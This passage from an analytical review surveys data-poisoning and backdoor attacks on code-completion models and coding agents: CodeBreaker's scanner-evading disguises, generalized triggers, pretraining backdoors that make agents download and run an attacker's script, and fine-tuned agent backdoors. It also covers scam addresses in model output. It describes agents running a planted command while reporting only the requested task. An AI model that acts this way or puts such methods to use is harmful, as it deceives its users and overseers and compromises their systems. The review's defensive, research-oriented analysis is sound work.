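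TrojanPuzzle's poisoned files were hard to recognise, but the code that the model wrote contained the flaw in its usual form, so a scanner could catch it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed this weakness in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* with an attack called CodeBreaker. They had GPT-4 rewrite the flawed code so that it worked the same way but scanners didn't recognise the flaw, and trained the model to write this disguised version.

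The researchers used the smallest CodeGen model and the same poison rate of 0.2%, and their main target was the rare web-page flaw. After one pass through the data, a version disguised to evade both scanners and GPT-4 appeared in 185 of 400 completions (46%) when the prompt contained the trigger comment, and in one of 400 when it did not. After three passes, the rate with the trigger was 35%. For the comment trigger, the researchers checked the code by hand and excluded cases where the model had mangled the flaw so that it no longer worked.

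A trigger works only if programmers type it, so the team also tried a line that web programmers write routinely. The model produced the flaw in 175 of 400 completions with that line, but also in 31 of 400 without it, which makes the attack easier to discover. Yan and colleagues and Aghakhani and colleagues each tested three settings for the randomness of the model's output and reported the highest result, so a model running at one fixed setting would probably produce flaws somewhat less often than these numbers suggest.

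### Freeing the attack from a shared word

TrojanPuzzle only works if the trigger and the flaw share a word, because the model copies the missing piece of the flaw from the trigger. This rules out many combinations. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, removed this restriction in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*. They taught the model a rule for turning a word in the trigger into the missing piece, even when the two are unrelated. An attacker can then use text already in the victims' files as the trigger. Their main trigger was a licence notice found in 0.13% of the training files.

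Getting such files into training data needn't be expensive. Developers often select repositories by how many stars GitHub users have given them. Rubel and colleagues cite a price of about $2 per star and a threshold of 600 stars, so an attacker could buy enough stars for a repository to qualify for around $1,200. Several public code datasets require no stars.

The team tested CodeGen models of three sizes at a poison rate of 2%, ten times the rate in the two previous studies. The table shows the share of all completions that contained the flaw, first without the trigger and then with it.

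| Planted flaw | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors can fetch files outside the intended folder | 7% → 64% | 7% → 77% | 6% → 73% |
| ECB encryption | 5% → 57% | 9% → 69% | 12% → 13% |
| Loading a data file can run hidden commands | 5% → 41% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 12% |
| Certificate checking switched off | 5% → 17% | 4% → 15% | 11% → 22% |
| Too few rounds of password hashing | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
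| Web pages can run an attacker's script | 1% → 1% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% |

The same method planted one flaw in most completions at every model size but failed completely with two others, so a single success rate for "insecure code" would hide these differences. Rubel and colleagues attribute the failure with web pages to the rarity of the relevant code, and the failure with password hashing to the difficulty of disguising a small number. Success didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. The team designed all the poison around the smallest model's numerical representation of words, which they suggest may have made the attacks more successful against the smallest and largest models than against the middle one.

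The certificate result is well below the 60% from user ratings, and Rubel and colleagues consider their certificate attack unviable in practice. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the 60% came from a single coding task, while the Karlsruhe team used 120 prompts and a less common way of switching off the check. At a rate of 22%, a developer who accepted hundreds of suggestions would still encounter the flaw fairly often.

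The choice of measure also matters. With the 6-billion-parameter model, 57% of the triggered prompts had at least one completion out of ten with certificate checking switched off. This measure, which Aghakhani and colleagues used, makes the 22% look much worse, but the share of prompts was already 41% without the trigger.

These results are from 2025, but the models are older. CodeGen dates from 2022, and even after fine-tuning on clean code, its 6-billion-parameter version solved only 12% of the problems in HumanEval, a basic programming test, on the first attempt. It completes code and was not post-trained as an assistant. The ratings attack worked on a chat model, but it came at the end of training, so no later stage could weaken it. The 2026 experiments by Hu and colleagues included a full post-training pipeline, but they planted commands for agents to run instead of flaws in code. It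 is therefore hard to predict from this work how well the effects of poisoned web code would survive the training of a current coding assistant. A more capable model has more knowledge of secure practice, which the poison would have to counteract, but it may also learn a subtle rule from fewer examples.

### What scanners and model reviewers caught

General tests of programming ability did not reveal the poisoning. The smallest CodeGen model solved 5.5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt after clean training and 5.3% after the certificate attack. Security tools were better at detecting the poisoning, although their success depended on whether the attacker had prepared for them.

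Scanners work well against undisguised poison when they have a suitable rule. In the Karlsruhe tests, Semgrep flagged 2,730 of 2,800 files in which the certificate flaw appeared openly, but none of the disguised files. The team had to add its own rules for five of the seven flaws, so a company relying on the default rules would have caught less of the undisguised poison.

A company that misses all the poison in its training data could still block the flaw by scanning what the assistant writes. TrojanPuzzle and the Karlsruhe attacks disguise only the training data, and the trained model writes the flaw in its ordinary form. Yan and colleagues report that scanners and GPT-4 could catch all the insecure suggestions that the earlier attacks produced.

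CodeBreaker was designed to defeat that second check, and it did so in its developers' tests. The disguised flaw got past five scanners, and more heavily disguised versions got past GPT-4 as a reviewer. This is partly because the team discarded any rewritten code that the tools still recognised, so the share of attempts that succeeded is a better measure of difficulty. When GPT-4 rewrote the certificate flaw, each scanner missed between 79% and 100% of the versions. Of 102 versions made with a standard set of code transformations, only two got past all five scanners.

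Timing favours the defender, because an attacker has to settle on a disguise before the model trains on it, while a company can update its scanner or switch to a stronger reviewer at any time afterwards. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model may easily detect a flaw that it missed. Disguised code also looks less natural, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, and could make a human reader suspicious.

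Two other defences look for traces of poison and don't require the defender to know the flaw. One ranks training files by how unusual the model's internal activity is when it processes them, and discards the most unusual. In the Karlsruhe tests, discarding 2% of the data removed 66% of the poison in the certificate attack, and discarding 3.9% removed all of it. The same method worked much less well for Schuster and colleagues, wrongly flagging 18% to 90% of clean examples. The Karlsruhe poison consisted of 40 files copied many times with small changes, which may have made it easier to spot. Copying also helped the attack. When the team avoided near-duplicates, the certificate flaw appeared in only 7% of triggered completions, compared with 6% without the trigger, so removing near-duplicate files could defeat this version of the attack.

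The other defence, called fine-pruning, switches off the least active parts of the network and then trains the model further on clean code. In the Karlsruhe tests, it cut the certificate flaw from 17% to 4% of triggered completions without reducing the model's general ability. This required 3 gigabytes of clean code, as much as the original fine-tuning. Aghakhani and colleagues used a smaller clean set of 10,000 files and saw a weaker effect. When ten of those files were poisoned, three rounds of fine-pruning did not weaken TrojanPuzzle. A company that can't guarantee clean training data may also be unable to guarantee clean data for fine-pruning.

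### How often developers accept the flaws

If nobody scans the code, the programmer is the last person who can stop the flaw. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this with 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts. Each developer completed three tasks, involving encryption, a database query and a DNS query. One group had a tool that completes code as the user types, another had a ChatGPT-like tool that writes code from a description, and the third had no tool.

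Developers with the ChatGPT-like tool accepted the poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. Their finished code was vulnerable in 70% to 100% of cases, so some of them apparently added other flaws. With the completion tool, 30% to 80% of the finished code was vulnerable. The 238 programmers in the team's survey, mostly computer science students, tended to trust completion tools more, so one might have expected the opposite result. Oh and colleagues suggest that developers get into the habit of copying generated code without reviewing it. A completion tool offers smaller pieces, and the user has to fit them into code they are already writing.

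These percentages are rough because each group had about ten people. Seven acceptances out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) offers more recent evidence about users. The researchers tampered with what users received from ChatGPT, either by changing the account's standing instructions or through a malicious browser extension, but didn't poison a model. The 21 participants, most of them graduate students with security training, had unlimited time to write a program that stores website comments in a database and another that encrypts text.

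Seven of the eight people in the first group submitted code with both planted flaws, as did 10 of the 13 in the second. Only two of the 21 reported anything odd, and neither suspected an attack. One of them submitted clean code after noticing unexpected text, but thought the text was something a previous participant had copied.

The first group, a sample of eight people, is the better guide to poisoning. In the second group, participants saw ChatGPT's original answer, and the extension replaced the code when they copied it. Someone could have reviewed the answer carefully, found nothing wrong and still pasted the flaw. That experiment measured whether people reread code after pasting it, whereas a poisoned assistant would show the flaw in its answer, where users could catch it before pasting.

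Programming experience seemed to help little. Participants with more of it missed slightly fewer flaws, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Those who said they had considered that ChatGPT's code might be malicious also missed fewer flaws, and this link was statistically significant by one measure and borderline by another. This is weak evidence that warning developers would protect them, because Ryu and colleagues tested several factors and asked the question after the task. The study is from 2026, but its sessions ran from November 2024 to May 2025. Participants also worked alone on short tasks, without the code review and automatic checks that many companies use.

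### Code that is insecure without any poisoning

Assistants write insecure code even when nobody has attacked them, which is a serious objection to this whole line of research. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, wrote 1,689 programs for situations where security flaws are common, and about 40% were vulnerable. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a review since updated to cover studies up to January 2026, lists 21 studies that describe flaws in code from language models. Seventeen of them report injection flaws, where a program treats a user's input as commands, and three report faulty certificate checking. The studies used different tasks and methods, so Basic and Giaretta don't compare their rates. There is therefore no general figure for ordinary insecurity to subtract from a poisoned model's result.

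As with false facts, each study needs its own baseline, a clean model with the same amount of extra training. Both models should answer the same prompts, with and without the trigger, and the researchers should count the planted flaw separately from other flaws. Rubel and colleagues did this when they tested their version of TrojanPuzzle on the smallest CodeGen model, using a planted flaw that lets visitors fetch files outside the intended folder.

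| Training data | Flaw without the trigger | Flaw with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 3% |
| 0.2% poisoned | 12% | 13% |
| 1% poisoned | 7% | 64% |
| 2% poisoned | 5% | 66% |

At a poison rate of 0.2%, the poisoned model wrote the flaw more often than the clean model did, but the trigger made no difference. The attack had made the model's code less secure for everyone without creating a backdoor. At 1%, the flaw was common when the trigger was present and almost as rare as in the clean model when it was absent. A study that reported only the last column would show that the attack got stronger, but not that it had become a backdoor.

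Some apparent successes largely disappear when compared with a clean model. With 2% poison, the same model produced a planted database flaw at least once in ten attempts for 22% of triggered prompts, while the clean model did so for 19%. The 22% is similar to TrojanPuzzle's average of 20.4%.

A successful attack can still do harm when the background rate of flaws is high. Accidental flaws are scattered across many kinds of mistake, and an outsider has to search for them, whereas an attacker can concentrate planted flaws in one company's files, in a form the attacker chose and knows how to exploit. However, Rubel and colleagues note that many of these flaws can do harm only if the program also handles input that an attacker can influence.

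The user studies also need a clean assistant as a baseline. Oh and colleagues compared the poisoned ChatGPT-like tool with a different kind of tool and with no tool, but not with a clean version of itself. Ryu and colleagues report no group that used ChatGPT without tampering. A clean assistant might have led some of the same people to submit vulnerable code, particularly in the encryption tasks, where outdated methods are a common mistake. The acceptance rates therefore show how rarely people catch a flaw once an assistant has written it, but not how many more flaws they would ship because of poisoning.

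## Scam addresses in code from production models

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader known online as r_ocky.eth reported losing about $2,500 after running a script that ChatGPT had written. The script sent his wallet's private key, which gives full control of the money in the wallet, to a thief's web address. The flaw came from a commercial product that no researcher had tampered with, unlike the insecure patterns planted in experiments on code assistants. The evidence points to a web search as the source of the address, though some security experts blamed poisoned training data. Later tests show that models also write scam addresses without searching.

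### How the trader lost his money

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation, which the trader made public. He asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a certain token. ChatGPT first wrote one for the wrong blockchain, then a harmless general one for the right one, Solana. He replied that the script had to buy from Pump.fun, a popular trading platform on Solana. Pump.fun had no official interface that let programs do this, and ChatGPT used a scam service called SolanaApis.

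The script contained errors, so the trader debugged it with ChatGPT several times before it ran. Within 30 minutes, his wallet was empty. Honest services never ask for a private key, because the user's own computer can sign each transaction and send only the signature. Someone who knew this could have spotted the problem by reading the code. In *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, Azuma (2024) reports that the trader traced the money to a wallet holding over $100,000 in apparently stolen funds, so he was probably not the only victim.

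Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, called the incident AI poisoning, and Azuma thought ChatGPT had probably learned the address in training. But an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* notes that the trader's screenshot shows a "sources" section. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), ChatGPT displays a button with that name below answers for which it has searched the web. OpenAI had launched search three weeks earlier, and according to its *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), ChatGPT can search without the user requesting it.

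The dates also make training an unlikely source. Yu said the scam's domain name was only two months old at the time of the theft, which dates its registration to around September 2024. ChatGPT search ran on a version of GPT-4o, whose training data ended in late 2023. OpenAI's release notes, quoted in Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025), show that even the January 2025 update extended the data only to June 2024. The model could hardly have learned an address that didn't exist yet, and it is very unlikely to have produced it by chance.

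The incident was therefore almost certainly a retrieval failure, not data poisoning. Chen and colleagues use it to introduce a study of what models absorb in training, but the study excludes material from search engines, so the example probably falls outside its scope.

### The campaign behind SolanaApis

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) describes how the security company Netcraft investigated the scam. The scammers promoted SolanaApis through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories. They used several fake GitHub accounts, with detailed biographies, profile pictures and believable coding histories, to share a trading bot that contained the malicious address. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the code into their own public projects.

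Rashid concludes that the scammers built these accounts to get into AI training data and that the plan was working. Rashid infers the first claim from how the accounts looked, but a convincing profile also fools human programmers, and tutorials full of the right keywords also attract search engines. The evidence for the second claim is that some of the five projects show signs of AI coding tools. Even if no model had learned the address, the projects' owners could have found the code themselves and used an assistant for the rest, or the assistant could have found it by searching.

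CryptoSlate reports that another security firm, Scam Sniffer, made a similar claim about a GitHub user who had created several repositories for the fake service. There is documentation of the repositories but not of whom they were meant for.

Netcraft also showed that a model can give a wrong address without a scammer having influenced it. Its researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered or had no active content. The models had apparently made up many of these 28, and a scammer who registered one could receive the visitors sent there.

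### How Scam2Prompt tests a model

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how often models write scam addresses when they can't search. They started with two public lists of scam sites, with over 300,000 entries in total. Most of the sites were dead or unusable, but 28,570 pages still had readable text.

The researchers gave a language model the address and text of each page and asked it to write programming requests that would lead another model to that page, using several keywords from the site. One request is for code to check in for an international flight through a service called Skyroutez, and another is for a link to the payment system of an online shop. None of the requests is an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules.

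GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for the requests. A program extracted every web address from the code and submitted each one to three scam detectors, ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. The code counted as a hit if any detector flagged an address, even if the code didn't work or the address was already in the request.

Three models wrote the requests and four answered them, giving twelve combinations. The hit rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94% and averaged 4.24%, across more than 265,000 requests and about a million programs. Making the models' output more random hardly changed the hit rate.

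The detectors can make mistakes, such as flagging an honest site that has recovered from a hijacking. Chen and colleagues argue that using three established detectors keeps errors low. Using three does mean fewer missed scams, but it also means more false alarms, because a flag from any one of them is enough. The detectors also aren't independent of the starting lists, since ChainPatrol draws on one of those lists.

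### Did the models remember the addresses or guess them?

Chen and colleagues see the hits as evidence that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. This is probably partly true, but many hits have a simpler explanation.

All four models produced a hit on 3,150 requests, and 1,991 of these requests already contained a known scam site's address or domain. Those 1,991 requests alone account for at least 18% of all the hits in the first study. A model that repeats an address from the request has failed to recognise a scam, but it doesn't need to have seen the address in training.

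In other cases, the model could work out the address from the service's name. The paper follows one request from start to finish, about a Bitcoin-mixing service whose name ends in ".IO" and is therefore also a web address. All four original models used that address, some with "api" in front. Six of the seven newer models tested later did the same, and the seventh, GPT-5, refused. The code from Grok Code Fast 1 included comments that the address was assumed and that the user should check it. Chen and colleagues kept this request because the address differed from the one on their starting list, but that doesn't show that any of the models had memorized it.

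The four models' output had 2,029 malicious domains in common, which Chen and colleagues attribute to training data drawn from the same public internet. But the models also answered the same requests, and the published examples nearly always name a service, so models guessing a domain from that name would often produce the same one.

One result does suggest that knowledge plays a part. Chen and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on selected requests. When the request named a scam address, all three had a hit rate of about 46%. When it didn't, the rate was 31% for the smallest model and about 40% for the two larger ones. Larger models may remember more scam sites, but they may also just write more complete programs, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

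A control experiment could show whether models memorized the scam addresses or guessed them. Researchers could invent services, register the most obvious address for each and make the same kind of request. If models wrote these addresses about as often as they write scam addresses, most of the scam addresses would be guesses.

The difference also affects how to interpret the 62 scam sites that the study got added to a public blocklist. The models had written these addresses, at least one detector had flagged them, and the cryptocurrency company MetaMask confirmed them before adding them to its list. This result is useful however the models arrived at the addresses. But Chen and colleagues also infer that the sites had probably been active for over a year, because the models' training data was that old. If a model guessed an address, the site could be much newer. The sites were also missing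 only from the lists the team started with, which doesn't mean that no security company knew about them.

### Why 4% and 47% can't be compared

To test newer models, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from the requests on which all four original models had failed. These made up 1.2% of the total. The team took all 1,159 that didn't name a known scam address and a random 400 that did. Three reviewers removed requests that weren't genuine programming tasks, leaving 1,377.

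The table shows the results for seven models released in 2025. Some models refused many requests, so the last column covers only the 637 that all seven completed.

| Model | Hits, all 1,377 requests | Refused | Hits, 637 shared requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 45.4% |
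| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 49.1% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 4.24% from the first study, which is an average over all the requests. The benchmark contains only the hardest requests, and by design the four original models would score 100% on it. The difference of up to eleven times therefore does not show that models became that much more dangerous in a year.

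GPT-4o provides a better comparison. When the team gave it the same 1,377 requests again in November 2025, it produced a hit on 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have improved the model. Part of the drop could also come from the selection, since requests that a model failed once will include some on which it usually succeeds. All seven newer models did better than that 50%, some slightly and some by a lot. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because the requests were chosen partly on the basis of its own failures.

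Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 comes mostly from refusals. On the shared requests, the difference between them could be due to chance, but both did clearly better than the other five models. More recent training data doesn't explain the ranking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same cutoff date and very different results.

Neither study shows how often an ordinary programmer would receive a scam address. Even the 4.24% comes from requests based on scam pages, and the rate for everyday programming is probably far lower. Someone who asks for code to use Skyroutez has already found or heard of the scam. The trader in 2024 asked about a legitimate platform and received a fraudulent service, which is worse because he had no reason to be suspicious. The hit rates don't separate these two situations, and they may not apply to current models because they describe models from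 2025 and earlier.

### Why safety filters missed the addresses

Companies often add a separate filter that checks a model's output for harmful content. Chen and colleagues ran three of these filters on the code that had counted as hits. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails flagged 8 of 3,441 programs, or 0.2%, even though the team had added the use of scam sites to the filter's list of forbidden content. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged the most, at 8.4%, which rose to 15% when the team gave it the request as well as the code.

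These filters classify text by its meaning, and a program that contacts a scam site can look exactly like one that contacts a bank. The danger depends on who controls the address, which the filter can't determine from the code. Chen and colleagues recommend extracting each address and checking it against blocklists before the user sees the code, and they knew of no production model that did this.

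Such a check would have caught every hit in the study, but only because the study defined hits with the same kind of check. It would be less reliable against a new site that nobody has reported. SolanaApis was about two months old when the trader lost his money.

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o access to web search and told it to verify every address. Its hit rate fell from 50% to 29%. Sometimes the search found nothing that clearly identified the site as a scam, and sometimes the model used the address anyway. Search can also introduce a scam address that the model would not have produced from memory, as apparently happened in 2024.

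### Poisoning or contamination?

Data poisoning requires an intention to influence a model. Most of the sites on the starting lists exist to cheat people. If a crawler collected them along with the rest of the web, the result is *contamination*, harmful training data that nobody aimed at a model. Chen and colleagues use both terms, at one point calling their result a "data poisoning issue", but their test can't show what the scammers intended. To the extent that the models learned these addresses, accidental contamination is the better description for most of them.

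SolanaApis may be an exception. Its scammers published far more supporting material than a simple fake website needs, and some of it may have been meant for AI systems. But they could have been targeting AI search tools rather than models in training, and material written to appear in ChatGPT's search results would not be data poisoning in the sense used here.

Material that makes little sense if meant for human readers would be stronger evidence of intent, such as text that crawlers can read but visitors can't see, or large numbers of repositories that nobody links to or visits. Pages published just before a known crawl, or messages in which the scammers discuss training data, would be even more convincing.

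Proof of intent would not show that the attack had worked. To test this, researchers could compare models trained before and after the campaign, without search, on requests that mention Pump.fun but not SolanaApis. If only the later models recommended the fake service, they had probably learned it in training. Suitable models exist, since two companies in the benchmark give cutoff dates of January and March 2025 for their models, several months after the scam's domain appeared.

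A single campaign can also involve both deliberate and unintentional poisoning. The scammers may have written their repositories for AI systems. The five people who copied the code had no such aim, but their projects could also carry the address into future training data. Developers can filter out known scam addresses without knowing why anyone published them, but scammers can change the address. SolanaApis had moved to a new domain by August 2025.

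## Coding agents that run an attacker's command

The trader who lost $2,500 had to run ChatGPT's script himself, but a coding agent would have run it for him. In an agent, the model writes a command, and a program called a *harness* executes it and returns the output for the model to use in its next step. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kerkoporta* that the harness often has the same permissions as the user. With those permissions, a poisoned model can delete, copy or install anything the user can.

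### What execution changes

A planted command can do damage seconds after the model writes it, whereas a flaw in suggested code may take months to do harm, and a reviewer or scanner can stop it before then.

An agent that executes a command immediately skips the developer's reading and the code review, tests and security scans that normally follow it. Losing the developer's reading may not matter much, since developers in an earlier experiment accepted 70% to 90% of the poisoned code from a ChatGPT-like tool. The damage can also be harder to undo, because a company can't take back a password that an agent has already sent out, as it could fix a flaw found before anyone exploited it.

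If an agent will run a command for the attacker, the attacker also doesn't need to plant flaws that leave the program working. The command only has to run once, and it can run alongside the work the user asked for. In an example from *Kerkoporta*, a user asks an agent to find unfinished tasks in some code. The agent searches for them, runs the planted command at the same time and mentions only the search in its reply.

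Attackers don't need poisoning to make an agent run a command. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla. The team showed how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could fetch and run hostile code while following the routine setup steps of a clean-looking repository. This was prompt injection, and nobody had tampered with the model. The advantage of a backdoor is that the text that activates it doesn't have to contain or lead to any instructions, and can be a harmless phrase already on the victim's computer.

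### A backdoor planted in pretraining

Hu and colleagues studied an attacker who can only put text on the web and knows nothing about the later stages of training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of that text was poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that answer a request with a command.

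The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the command, and so can decide what harm to do long after the model is trained.

The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. That company's computers would probably have such paths already, so the attacker wouldn't have to place anything. The second trigger worked equally well on paths from the poison and on new ones, so the models had learned the general pattern.

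The poison worked much better as prose than as conversations. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent responds to the trigger, while others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary technical prose. With the file-path trigger, the largest model wrote the planted command at least once in 32 tries for 3.2% of prompts after training on conversations, and for 92.7% after training on prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrote the habit learned from the conversations but not the belief learned from the prose. The prose was also more varied, with 50 writing styles instead of 20, which may explain part of the gap. The results below are all for prose.

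### How to read 92.7%

A single-try rate much lower than 92.7% could produce the same figure. If all tries were independent and had the same chance of success, p, then

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

and p would be about 7.9%. A model that wrote the planted command in one try out of 13 would therefore be enough.

The actual single-try rate was 50.9%, so the attack was much stronger than the 32-try figure alone guarantees. The formula gives the wrong answer because some prompts are more vulnerable than others. If each prompt had a 50.9% chance per try, almost all would have produced the command within 32 tries, but 7.3% did not.

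With the rare string, the model wrote the command in 1.8% of tries. If those successes had been spread evenly across prompts, 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, the model wrote it in roughly one try in six.

The single-try rate is the risk to a user who gives the agent one triggered request. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try figure because an attacker whose trigger comes up repeatedly needs only one success. But that figure comes from repeating the same request 32 times, while real users send different requests. If 32 randomly chosen requests contained the rare string, a model with the average single-try rate would give the attacker about a 44% chance of at least one success, so the reported 10.5% understates that attacker's chances.

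The team scored the models' output without running it. They used another language model to check a sample of the planted commands from the file-path tests, and it classified 98.5% of them as functional.

### What clean training removed

The table shows the single-try rate after each stage, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the finished agent's 32-try figure.

| Trigger and model size | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | At least one hit in 32 |
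|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

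The backdoor worked more often after supervised fine-tuning. Before that stage, a model hasn't learned the format in which an agent receives requests, so it rarely writes the planted command. A developer who tested for the backdoor only before fine-tuning would have badly underestimated it.

Preference tuning then had almost no effect. Reinforcement learning lowered the mid-sized model's rate with file paths by about a fifth but did not lower the largest model's. This is probably because clean data contains no triggered requests, so training never penalises the planted response.

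The finished agents never wrote the planted command in response to 300 ordinary requests for shell commands. When the team removed the trigger from the rare-string prompts, up to 0.06% of answers still contained the command. Even at that low rate, a popular agent would write the command by accident fairly often, which would harm users the attacker wasn't targeting and might expose the backdoor.

The test prompts for the file-path trigger all ask the agent to set something up. They should be compared with the same requests using another company's name in the path, but Hu and colleagues report no such test. Unpoisoned models never wrote the attacker's command, so the poison clearly caused the poisoned models to write it, but the setup requests may have helped to activate the poison. The rare-string prompts excluded requests to download or install anything, so some of the difference between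 50.9% and 1.8% may come from the requests and not the triggers.

Ordinary tests gave no warning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

### Model size and the amount of poison

In the main experiments, larger models were on average more vulnerable to both triggers, but results varied widely between runs. With file paths, the middle model's single-try rate ranged from 1.5% to 25.7% across its three runs.

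Smaller experiments don't show the same trend. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, the 32-try figure was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The larger models also trained on more text, so their poison rates were lower. Each figure comes from a single run, and the middle model's 20.8% is far above its 4.0% average at four times the poison rate, which suggests that single runs are unreliable.

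The main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents per model, or 100 million tokens. If each attempted web comment had a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, an attacker would need nearly 400 million attempts to deliver that many documents.

Much smaller amounts had little effect. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model wrote the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual tries. The paper's abstract mentions this low dose in the same sentence as the 92% success rate, but that rate is for file paths. With file paths, the team tried 2,500 documents only on the two smaller models, whose finished agents never wrote the command. With 250 documents, the attack failed at every model size.

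### Poisoned fine-tuning data and checkpoints

Poisoning a later stage of training takes far fewer examples. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's account of attacks on post-training, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (files containing a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run remote code. *Kerkoporta*, by researchers at Microsoft and Northeastern University, tests such an attack in detail. It shares three authors with *Trained to betray*.

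The attacker in *Kerkoporta* fine-tunes an open model on poisoned examples and publishes the result, perhaps as an improved coding agent. This attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process, as in model poisoning, so the success rates are not comparable with those for poisoning pretraining data.

Syros and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which had already been through extensive post-training. The training data contained about 2,400 clean solved coding tasks, 600 or 1,200 poisoned ones, and a clean counterpart for each poisoned task. They report poison rates of 25% and 50% relative to the original 2,400 or so clean tasks, but poison made up about 17% or 25% of the final mix.

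One of the three planted commands deleted the agent's working folder, another made the computer send the user's later commands to the attacker, and the third let the attacker connect to the machine. An attack counted as a success only if the harness executed the command and the command had its intended effect, a stricter standard than in the pretraining study.

On tasks similar to the training data, the attack succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. On five real GitHub projects that were not in the training data, it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time at the lower dose and 84% to 95% at the higher one. With one of the commands, it was also tested on those projects at doses of 10% or less and never succeeded. The attack therefore needed a large dose, and someone who slipped a few bad examples into another company's dataset would probably fail with this method. The results give more reason to avoid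 running a stranger's model than to avoid using a slightly contaminated dataset.

Fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary coding tasks, which could have discouraged people from using them. On one set of terminal tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.6%, while the attack's success rate rose slightly to 96.2%. Syros and colleagues note that people have a reason to adopt a poisoned model if it outperforms the original. However, the original did not receive the reinforcement learning, and a clean model that did might score just as well. The larger model's average scores did not fully recover, mostly because it ran out of time on more tasks.

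The backdoor also depended on the model's written reasoning. The poisoned examples included reasoning that mentioned the trigger. Without that reasoning, success on the unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. Anyone who read the agent's reasoning might therefore have noticed the attack. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless, so future attacks may be harder to notice this way.

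The success rate also depended on the harness. The poisoned examples came from Claude Code, where the smaller model's success rate was 97%. It fell to 74% in a harness called Pi and to 37% in OpenAI's Codex, which expects commands in a different form. The team could also restrict the backdoor to Claude Code, so that it never activated in Pi. A company that tests a model in one harness and uses it in another could miss such a backdoor.

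Syros and colleagues ran their attacks in sandboxes and did not upload the poisoned models to public hubs, so their study is not evidence of attacks in the wild. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), Microsoft has not seen any attacker use Lazarus, a related technique that plants a backdoor by directly editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. Lazarus requires no poisoned data, so that statement does not cover poisoned datasets or checkpoints in general.

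### Is this still code-pattern modification?

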